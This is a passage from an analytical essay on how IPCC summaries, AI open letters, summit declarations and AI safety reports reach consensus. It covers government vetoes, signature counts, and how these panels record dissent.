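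Most of the sensitive passages grew, but a few shrank sharply. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by 27 per cent overall, while its section on international cooperation lost two-thirds of its words. The summary also lost three figures that showed emissions by region or income group. (Hughes counts four, probably because delegates also removed half of another figure.) Mach and colleagues accept that cuts on this scale may reduce the scope and balance of a summary's conclusions and so distort its content. Their study is good evidence that governments don't routinely remove large parts of these summaries, but a word count can't show whether they weakened the claims that remained.

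### The Berlin dispute

The economist Robert Stavins, who shared responsibility for the section on international cooperation, describes its approval in a public protest letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). Delegates reached the section at about 10 pm on Friday, the last scheduled day. They wouldn't discuss it in the full session, so the chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable text. The group removed almost 75 per cent of the section, cutting whatever made any one government uncomfortable. Mach and colleagues report a lower figure, probably because they counted from an earlier draft.

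He didn't blame the delegates. Several of them also negotiated for their countries in the UN climate talks, so the IPCC was asking them to approve a critical review of research on their own work. He thought no text on international cooperation could win approval this way and remain scientifically complete.

The three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the approved text, and that the deleted findings were still in the Technical Summary and the full report. Both points are true, but the authors' agreement means little. In an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Stavins explains that he "eventually gave in" because a refusal would have brought down the whole summary. In a follow-up post, *Understanding the IPCC* (2014), he also noted in the governments' favour that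 they had deleted text from his section but never added any.

The philosopher John Broome had a different experience at the same meeting. In *At the IPCC*, he recalls spending three and a half days negotiating one page on ethics and other approaches to climate policy. His longer account, *A philosopher at the IPCC*, adds that the page grew to three. He thought the passages on ethics had lost content even though the text was longer.

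Broome also watched a dispute over figures showing that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had risen sharply in the previous decade. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on removing the figures, and then on removing references to the chapters containing the same information. The Netherlands unsuccessfully proposed a footnote recording its objection and listing the missing figures. Broome found no scientific error in the figures and called their deletion censorship.

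According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the opposing countries complained that the categories came from the World Bank, sorted countries by their income at a single moment, and ignored history. Hughes adds that developing countries can use the approval process to challenge an account of climate change written mostly by scientists from richer countries. These would have been good reasons to ask for another chart, such as one showing each country's emissions since 1850, but they don't justify removing the references to the original chart.

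Field has remained the best-known defender of the process. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, he calls it "a little jewel" that lets scientists try out their explanations on the people who will use them. In the article that quotes Stavins, Field insists that the approved text was entirely consistent with the science, though he concedes that some statements ended up "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements". But consistency is a weak test, because the imaginary power-grid panel's sentence, that AI "could contribute to serious attacks on infrastructure", met it while leaving out nearly everything the panel's members believed.

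The stronger part of the defence is political, because governments that have approved a summary find it harder to dispute the findings later. Stavins agrees that their unanimous acceptance of human-caused climate change is significant. But De Pryck reports that after approving a 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. At that year's climate talks, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

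### Approvals since Berlin

Stavins fared better that autumn in Copenhagen, where governments were approving the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of all three working groups. In *The Final Stage of IPCC AR5* (2014), he describes meeting nearly a dozen delegations one at a time and answering most objections by adding accurate text from the underlying reports. His section in the main report lost only one sentence. Governments adopt that document section by section, which probably helped. But the authors had left the material deleted in Berlin out of the Synthesis Report's own summary because they saw no point in trying to restore it. Stavins calls this self-censorship, and a comparison of drafts with approved texts, like the one Mach and colleagues made, can't detect it.

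In 2022 the mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted to make it harder to use, since ministers and journalists need short messages. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* reports that during approval of the 2023 Synthesis Report, China tried to remove the finding that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C. China was willing to leave the numbers in a chart, which would have kept the data in the report but in a form that speeches rarely quote.

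A government that dislikes a report's possible findings can gain more by delaying the report than by weakening a sentence in it. At a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025, governments approved the outlines of the next three IPCC working group reports but couldn't agree on when the reports should be finished (Climate Analytics, 2025). The date matters because the UN will soon review progress on climate change again and will want the new findings in time. The governments also failed to agree on a planned methodology report about removing carbon dioxide from the air, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*.

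### What a veto tells the reader

Stavins describes each government as having something close to a veto, so a claim's presence in the summary is much better evidence than its absence. A claim that hurts powerful interests gets in only if the authors can support it and its opponents can't keep it out. A missing claim may be false, minor, or true but awkward for somebody.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a claim embarrassing to oil exporters is true. The claim has a 40 per cent chance of surviving government approval if it is true, but only a 2 per cent chance if it is false, because the exporters' experts would find the flaw. Finding the claim in the summary should raise the reader's confidence to about 95 per cent, while not finding it should lower their confidence only to 38 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a claim's presence is stronger evidence than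 its absence whenever opponents can block many true claims and nearly all false ones.

One claim that survived such opposition was the carbon budget, the idea that the total carbon dioxide people ever emit largely determines how much the planet warms. *Changing climate change* says that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil all opposed references to it in the 2013 summary. The summary's writers had heard to expect resistance and prepared for it. By some reports, the carbon budget was the last part of the summary to be approved. The passage on cumulative emissions was almost twice as long after the approval process as before.

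In Berlin, the draft attributed 80 per cent of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" and extend the period to four decades, arguing that the share would then be lower. The approved sentence gives about 78 per cent for 1970–2010 and a similar share for 2000–2010. These figures also include industrial processes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the draft's. Still, readers have more reason to trust the number because a major oil exporter tried to change it.

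A country is in a weaker position when it objects alone. Hughes reports that Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection at the 1995 approval when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. In 2014, it won with the support of a coalition.

The inference holds only if someone in the room has both a motive and the means to object. It fails when all the powerful parties want the same omission. Stavins thought that nearly every delegate in his contact group, from rich and poor countries, wanted to protect a negotiating position. If so, findings critical of the negotiations had only the authors to defend them, and we can't tell from their absence whether they were true. Similarly, winning every government's approval is no test of a sentence that suits them all.

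Many governments also lack the means to object, so their silence is weak evidence of consent. Hughes found that, of the 177 countries that had attended at least one session approving a Synthesis Report, 104 sent a single delegate on average. One person can't sit in two contact groups at once or check three long reports. About 30 governments take an active part, and in the latest cycle the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions.

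A government's veto also cannot restore what the authors themselves left out. In 2007, for example, they omitted an estimate of how much sea level could rise if ice sheets flowed faster. And if the authors share a mistake that no government has any reason to challenge, it will remain in the approved summary.

### What approval would do to an AI report

Neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN panel's report goes through anything like this. Pearce and Mahony (2023) warn that copying the IPCC's model for other issues can cause problems unless people first study its role in climate science and politics. That role is closely tied to treaty talks, and the worst losses in Berlin came where the text touched on a deal governments were then negotiating. Governments would probably edit an AI summary more lightly until they began negotiating limits on AI, when they would most need it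 to be accurate.

The main benefit of government approval would be a kind of evidence that no AI report now offers. If the United States and China both approved the sentence "AI agents can break into most hospital networks without human help", readers could give it a lot of weight, because both governments have companies to protect and specialists who could test the claim, and neither could easily dismiss it later.

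But the two governments share some interests. Both want their developers to succeed and have military uses for AI, so they might prefer a summary that barely mentions military risks, or any danger serious enough to justify stopping development. Countries without large AI companies could side with the authors, as several Caribbean states often did in the latest climate approvals. But most of these countries' delegations would include no one who had tested an advanced AI system.

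If governments had to approve a summary on AI risk, they would probably remove comparisons between countries first. A chart of which countries' developers let outsiders test their systems would be very useful to ministers, but about as unwelcome as the income-group figures were in Berlin. Warnings about unlikely disasters would also be easy to remove, because the evidence for them is mostly indirect and any government could call them speculative. The approval session might last only a week or two, but the rounds of written comments before it would delay the report, and findings about AI can go out of date within months.

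An AI panel could keep most of the benefit of government approval with fewer of the drawbacks. The scientists would first publish their full report and summary under their own names. Governments would then adopt the summary section by section, and any government that objected would have to say so in a footnote. Readers would learn which claims were adopted despite objections, and they could still read the rejected ones in the scientists' version. De Pryck mentions related proposals for the IPCC, such as drawing more attention to the Technical Summaries and moving the most political questions to a process that governments don't control. None of this would stop self-censorship, since authors who expect objections may still write a more cautious draft.

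## Short AI declarations: signatures, government negotiation and wording

Governments take a week or more to approve a thirty-page climate summary. The best-known declarations on AI fit on a page, and some are a single sentence, so the choice of a few words matters a great deal, as does the way people agreed on them. A handful of organisers settle the wording of a signed statement before collecting names, and anyone who disagrees stays off the list. The hosts of a summit want every government to sign the declaration, so a government that disagrees can hold out until the disputed content is removed.

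### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. The letter is several hundred words long and covers much more than the pause. It describes an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, raises the question of whether people should "automate away all the jobs", and lists policies including new regulators, watermarks and liability for harm.

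Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when they were asked to sign. They could only accept or reject the text as a whole.

The list of names was unreliable at first. The letter reached social media before the institute was ready, and some people maliciously added the names of others who hadn't signed. Staff then tightened their checks. The total is also uncertain. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's page shows 31,810, perhaps because staff later removed names they couldn't verify.

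The letter also gained authority by citing experts' research, which doesn't require their consent as signing does. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts cited in the letter had expressed concern about it.

### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories, including nearly all those from MIT, to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in conversation.

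Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

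The signatories wanted the letter to get attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it made it somewhat easier for companies to be cautious, while others hoped regulators or the public would take notice. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market. Beyond that, they had little in common, though each counted as one signature. James Koppel believed that nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to build, and that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing".

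The study can't show how common such doubts were, because only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, MIT was over-represented, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. It was also a paper for a university course. Everyone who signs a fixed text formally endorses all of it, but the study found that some of these experts treated signing as a vote for the letter's general direction. Anyone who cites the letter as expert testimony on the loss of human control is therefore relying partly on people who never gave that testimony.

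### Twenty-two words

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety kept its statement on extinction to one sentence. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, the aim was to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought a long list of proposed measures would dilute the message. Leaving out contentious material also dilutes a climate summary, and here the organisers left it out before anyone had objected.

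They first showed the text to a few eminent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then spread to several big laboratories, where some employees signed, and by the day of publication it had more than 350 signatures. Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, but the heads of three of them signed the extinction statement. A plausible reason is that the pause would have interrupted their work, whereas the statement let each of them decide what making the risk a "global priority" required.

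Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. Unlike an anonymous survey, a signed statement makes its signers' views public, and worried researchers can see from the respected names on it that it is safe to speak. But each famous name also makes the next signature easier, so later signers are less independent of one another than the first few.

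Missing names are hard to interpret. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, hadn't signed when the statement appeared, and he had long dismissed fears of this kind. But a professor of AI, writing in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, supported reducing any such risk and still objected to the wording, which he thought was bound to cause alarm and should have been more specific. Someone with his view might decline to sign because of the wording alone.

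Some other signatures are also hard to interpret. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. That is a good reason for a citizen to sign, but it is not evidence of what AI will do.

### What a count of signatures can't show

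Suppose 1,000 experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are spread evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, and each expert signs any statement they accept. A statement acceptable to anyone who puts the chance at 1 per cent or more would get 950 signatures. A bolder one, acceptable only to those who put it at 10 per cent or more, would get 500. The experts would look nearly unanimous in the first case and evenly split in the second, even though their opinions are the same.

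The shorter list gives more information about each person on it. Its signatories' average estimate is 15 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the longer list. An organiser who wants many signatures will still choose the weaker text.

Neither count shows how many people were asked. If another organiser took the weaker text to 1,900 experts in a more sceptical field, where estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, half would accept it.

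| Experts asked | Their estimates | Average estimate | Text acceptable from | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 20% | 10% | 1% | 950 |
| 1,000 | 0 to 20% | 10% | 10% | 500 |
| 1,900 | 0 to 2% | 1% | 1% | 950 |

A newspaper could print the same headline about 950 experts for the first and last rows, although the average estimate is ten times as high in one field as in the other.

Organisers often have some of the missing information. Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers in the weeks before the pause letter appeared. The institute could have published how many people it invited and how many declined, as is standard in good surveys.

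### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement with more than 200 signatories. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that sixteen of them are Nobel laureates. Two days later the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

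The four-sentence text says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years. It says this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and "could" bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must study the economics of such AI and build the institutions needed to steer it "in a direction that complements humans".

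Axios attributes the breadth of support, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, to text that was "tight and vague". The sentence about jobs is an example, because it covers only what "could" happen. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. All sixteen could have signed the sentence despite these differences. Their answers are better evidence of what economists expect for employment than the 2,000 signatures are, even though sixteen economists chosen by a newspaper are a poor sample.

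The last sentence of the statement is more contentious and may have been negotiated privately. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says he "had a hand in revising" the text after the organisers approached him, because he didn't feel able to sign the first version. He has argued for over a decade that people should redirect AI towards complementing workers. Acemoglu doesn't specify which words he changed, but the economics blogger Noah Smith, who quotes him in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (2026), bets that they were the ones about steering.

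If so, organisers of a signed statement do negotiate its wording, but only with people whose names they particularly want. Everyone else receives a fixed text. A reader who sees Acemoglu's name beside that of someone who signed on the second day can't tell that only one of them helped write it.

Smith refused to sign for two reasons. He thinks nobody can steer a technology in this way, because inventors don't know whether businesses will use it to replace workers or to help them. He also feared that the organisers would follow up with specific policies, and that few people would remember who had signed only the first statement. He does consider AI a very severe security threat.

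Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-standing co-author, refused to sign for different reasons. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee complains that "may" is too weak a verb for AI's growing power. But he doubts that the transformation will be as fast as the statement suggests, dislikes seeing the risks listed before the benefits, and objects strongly to governments steering AI before they know its effects. He begins his own version by saying AI is "likely to" become radically more powerful and ends it by calling for building the ability to respond quickly. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution also objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

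McAfee's absence from the list could easily mislead a reader, since his own prediction that AI will become much more powerful is firmer than the statement's wording. In a negotiation, he might have traded his support for a change to the last sentence, as Acemoglu apparently did. Because the text was fixed, his only public options were to sign, stay silent or write an essay, and most experts who decline to sign don't write one.

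It also matters who employs the organisers and signatories. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when the statement came out, and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. The claim that AI may outdo the Industrial Revolution suits these companies, so their support for it is weak evidence that it is true.

### A ban until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 is nearly as short as the extinction statement but demands far more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Governments could lift the ban only with strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

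The superintelligence statement's signatories range from Bengio and Hinton to the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* recorded 32,214 signatures soon after the statement was published, and the institute's website has since shown 134,015. Most of the roughly 100,000 later signatories are unlikely to be AI experts, so the growth reflects publicity and public concern more than expert judgement.

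The missing names are more informative this time, because the organiser has said whom he asked to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote that he had personally offered every chief executive of a leading American AI company the chance to sign, and that none did. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, reproduces his account. Three of those executives had signed the extinction statement in 2023. It seems likely that they were willing to call AI dangerous but not to support a ban on what their companies were trying to build, though their views may have changed in the two years between the statements.

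Some people also stayed off the list out of fear. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't worried about his career. Tegmark then invited employees to promise to sign if some number of colleagues, such as five or ten, did the same. Other organisers could copy this idea, since it lets people reveal an unpopular view without being the first.

| Statement | Who settled the words | What it asks for | What its signatories could still disagree about |
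|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Institute staff, after consulting Bengio, Russell and others | A six-month halt to the largest training runs | In practice, nearly everything except that AI was moving too fast |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | A high global priority | How likely extinction is, and what to do about it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban with conditions for lifting it | How to enforce the ban, and what would satisfy the conditions |
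| Economists' statement, July 2026 | Four organisers, with revisions by Acemoglu | Research and new institutions | Every forecast, and every specific policy |

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected that any workable version of the superintelligence ban would be much less pleasant to sign. He thought it would require global coordination that could itself be dangerous. He also wrote that the "until proven safe" part worried him, and that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the organisers included that part to win over people like Ball.

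Tegmark answers that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of leaving details to lawmakers. But lawmakers settled those definitions themselves, and no law made the end of the child labour ban depend on what scientists came to believe. The superintelligence statement makes the end of its ban depend on "broad scientific consensus", so the meaning of that phrase determines how long the ban would last.

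### Who would certify the consensus

The second condition, public support, can be measured. Mowshowitz reports that the institute's own poll found 64 per cent agreement with the statement. Scientific consensus is harder to measure because the statement does not specify who would certify it, how to test for it or what level of agreement is required.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe what such a ban might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built by current methods to be fatal. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

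They are much less precise about how the ban would end. They suggest conditions such as "an established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, a research field with years of success on such problems, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring, but leave the details open to debate. An executive council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. These two governments would presumably decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, even though both have an enormous stake in the answer.

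*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers expert consensus as a possible sign that countries could safely end such an agreement. It notes that nobody has specified exactly what question the signatories would put to an expert council. The choice of question matters because "Is this method safe?" and "Is this the safest method we have?" could get opposite answers from the same people on the same evidence. Calling a method safe also involves a value judgement that no experiment can settle, since one expert might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and another only one in a million.

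The choice of members could matter even more. For example, a council of 100 experts might be able to certify a method only if 90 agree. If 15 members believe that no evidence could ever justify building superintelligence, no research result can lift the ban. If ten of those 15 were replaced by engineers who are easily satisfied, up to 95 members could agree, and the council could certify a method. Whoever chooses those ten members would then have more influence over the result than any researcher.

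Both groups fail the test of sensitivity because the 15 would vote no and the ten would vote yes whether or not the method worked. A high threshold for consensus also makes a lack of consensus poor evidence of danger, for the same reason that a claim's absence from a climate summary is poor evidence against that claim.

Even a council of open-minded experts would have only indirect evidence, because they couldn't test a method on a superintelligent system without building one. They would all have to extrapolate from the same experiments on weaker systems. If control methods fail only once a system becomes much more capable than its overseers, the experts could all agree and still be wrong. The years of success that Scher and colleagues want would help, because methods that have had many chances to fail deserve more trust. But a ban that restricts research may also limit those chances. Ball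 raised a similar problem when he wondered how existing research could continue in practice under the statement's terms.

Technical conditions would reduce the need to count opinions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses systems with provable safety guarantees, which it says many in the industry consider out of reach, and a complete catalogue of the features inside an AI system that would satisfactorily explain its output. Such conditions are harder to meet by filling a committee with people who already agree. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation, but experts would be arguing about something clearly defined.

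If governments ever adopt a consensus condition, they should decide what experts will be asked, what level of risk is acceptable, how experts will be chosen and what the voting threshold will be before the ban begins. Once a promising method exists, everyone will know which choices would lead to its approval.

Scher and colleagues also show how easily a signed statement can become a claim about consensus. They claim "a broad consensus" among researchers that misaligned AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and they mention the hundreds of prominent people who signed the extinction statement. In the same paragraph, they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The consensus claim and the survey result are compatible, because a person can take even a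 2 per cent risk of extinction very seriously, but they give different impressions of how worried the field is.

### What governments could agree on

A host who needs everyone's consent can't ignore the people who disagree. For the imaginary 1,000 experts to agree unanimously, the text would have to be acceptable to those who put the chance of extinction near zero, so it could do little more than call for further study. Unlike those experts, governments at an AI summit can refuse to endorse the text, and the organisers know this.

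The first three summits produced texts with very different passages on severe risk.

| Text | Who endorsed it | What it contains on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
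| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, without China | "Severe risks" from systems that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, without the United States or the United Kingdom | No warning of catastrophe; praise for the earlier summits' work on safety, and a promise to keep addressing risks to reliable information |

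The United States and China both agreed to the Bletchley sentence, although both have AI companies to protect and either could have insisted on removing "catastrophic". But the sentence was easy to accept because it refers only to "potential for" harm and gives no probability, date or action to follow. Their agreement is good evidence that neither government wanted to be seen dismissing the danger, and weak evidence of how large either thought the danger was.

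The Seoul ministers went further by describing specific abilities that would make a system dangerous and encouraging work on thresholds for deciding when a risk is severe. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), several governments had also agreed by then to form an international network of AI safety institutes. China's absence from the ministers' statement may have made the stronger wording possible, but the negotiators had also had six more months of research and discussion. If China's absence did help, the statement resembles the bolder text in the signature example, which fewer people signed.

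*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the open letters, Bletchley and Seoul as part of a trend that could make a moratorium on superintelligence more attractive to governments. The Paris text doesn't fit that trend, because it omitted the warning about catastrophe and the two governments that had done most to promote the Bletchley process refused to endorse it.

Britain and the United States had conflicting reasons for refusing to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Tougher language on security might have persuaded Britain to sign but made the United States more reluctant. The two refusals therefore shouldn't be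 counted together as votes for or against AI safety.

The absence of the warning from the Paris statement also doesn't prove that negotiators diluted the text. Readers can establish dilution only by comparing drafts of the same text, and Bletchley and Paris were different meetings with different hosts. The British AI Safety Summit was about the most advanced systems, while the French AI Action Summit had a much wider agenda, including jobs, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. French officials may never have drafted a sentence on catastrophe.

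A change of agenda can still remove a warning more thoroughly than a negotiation would. A government that wants to weaken an existing sentence has to object to it in front of others. When a new host drafts a statement from scratch, the sentence's supporters have to ask for it to be included, and they may decide that the argument isn't worth having. The effect resembles the climate authors' self-censorship after Berlin.

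India organised its 2026 AI Impact Summit around people, planet and progress. China signed the New Delhi Declaration, as it had the Paris one, and so did the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris over too much regulation. The New Delhi Declaration is non-binding, so the United States had little to fear from signing it. The declaration's broad support is a valuable sign that governments will keep meeting, but it is weak evidence about risk unless we know what the American negotiators would have refused to sign. Hosts could make future declarations more informative by publishing the first draft next to the final text, so that readers could see which warnings the negotiators removed and which the host never proposed.

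## What happens to experts who disagree

An expert who objects to a public statement can decline to sign it, but the members of an appointed panel are named before the writing begins. When a few of them disagree with the majority, the panel has to decide how to handle their disagreement.

In another version of the imaginary power-grid panel, eleven of the twelve members put the chance of a shutdown at 10 per cent. The twelfth, an engineer who used to run a grid control room, puts it at 40 per cent. The panel has at least six options.

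| What the panel does | What it publishes | What a reader learns about the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes the engineer | "10 per cent", from eleven members | Nothing |
| Persuades the engineer | "10 per cent", from twelve members | Nothing |
| Softens the text | "A shutdown is possible" | Nothing, and the majority's estimate has gone too |
| Adds a footnote | "10 per cent", with a note that one member thinks this too low | That it exists, and perhaps who disagrees |
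| Prints a minority report | "10 per cent", followed by the engineer's own argument | The reasons, which other experts can check |
| Shows the full spread | All twelve estimates | How many people disagree and by how much, but not why |

Persuading the engineer is the best outcome if the engineer discovers a mistake, but one of the worst if the engineer is just tired of arguing, and the published text is the same either way. Softening the statement to accommodate the engineer does the most damage, because readers lose the other eleven people's estimates. Publishing the average, 12.5 per cent, would hide the engineer's disagreement almost as well as excluding the engineer does.

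The engineer may be wrong, but readers would probably want to know that the one member who has run a power grid is also the most worried. They can learn this only if the panel names the engineer or prints the engineer's reasons.

### What the rules allow

The IPCC has had a rule about dissent almost from the start. According to Hughes, under the principles it agreed in 1991, governments had to try their best to reach consensus, and where they failed, differing views had to be "explained, and, upon request, recorded". De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, add that governments can make formal minority reports on a Summary for Policymakers but rarely do.

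The IPCC has been less clear about how it treats disagreement among scientists. In the foreword to its first report on climate science, in 1990, John Houghton conceded that a minority of opinions existed "which we have not been able to accommodate", and in the next sentence called the report an authoritative statement of the scientific community's views. He did not say who the dissenters were or what they thought. De Pryck and Hulme report that before the latest assessment, the IPCC asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" without specifying what that meant or how to do it.

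For the *International AI Safety Report*, the Chair makes the final decision when the Expert Advisory Panel can't agree. But under the UK government's 2024 procedures, members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The procedures give only panel members, not the writers or senior advisers, the right to insist on a footnote when they disagree. If Arvind Narayanan thought a passage exaggerated the danger, he could argue with the writers, resign or write an article elsewhere, but he couldn't insist on a footnote. So the experts most likely to hold a well-informed minority view have a weaker claim to space in the report than a civil servant on the panel.

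The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements among scientists as well as consensus. But it handles dissent among its own members with a disclaimer. It describes their position in a single sentence, as "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably "unilateral" should be "unanimous"), and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

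A disclaimer like this is compatible with very different states of opinion. Imagine a report with 100 findings and 40 authors, in which authors privately reject a finding 400 times out of a possible 4,000. Here are three ways that could happen:

- Four different people reject each finding, so every author rejects ten. The report is a fair average of a mildly divided group.
- The same four people reject everything. The panel contains a small opposition with a different view of the whole subject.
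- Everyone accepts 80 of the findings, and the other 20 split the panel in half. A government should treat those 20 as open questions.

In all three cases, the average finding has 90 per cent support and the panel could truthfully claim broad consensus. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had played down its disagreements, but the disclaimer makes it impossible to tell how much its members disagreed.

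### The dissents on record

The UK government said the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The report's "Differing views" page has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

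In his second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to consider regulation alongside technical solutions. He also wanted them to cover the use of human rights assessments before anyone builds or deploys an AI system, and called their absence a significant omission.

Neither entry disputes a finding. Yet the contributors to the same report wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. Only one of the 32 panel members put anything on record. The page doesn't show why the others didn't. They may have been satisfied or have won their arguments during drafting, and some may have thought an objection under their own name and country wasn't worth the trouble.

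Seoighe's request had some effect. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he says that he relayed the views of Irish academics, that they were particularly vocal about human rights, and that the British team addressed their objection in later versions. One of those academics, the AI ethicist Susan Leavy, became a senior adviser to the next edition. Because the objection was published, anyone could check whether the writers had responded to it.

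The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has no section for differing views, although the agreed procedures would have allowed one. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) confirms that the writers followed those procedures. The 2026 edition lists no such section in its contents either. That edition also has a narrower scope, which would have given an Irish expert with the same concerns about human rights a new reason to add a note of disagreement.

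Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the final version of the 2026 report, but the report includes no note about this. A Commerce Department official had sat on the advisory panel for the first two editions, and American officials had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition. The United States may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general. A one-sentence footnote explaining the decision would have been far more informative than the missing name.

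### How the reports describe a divided field

The 2024 procedures also ask the writers to report where and why experts outside the project disagree. The hardest case is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

In the 2024 report, Bengio and the other contributors found no consensus on how likely AI risks were or when they might occur. They traced much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those efforts would work.

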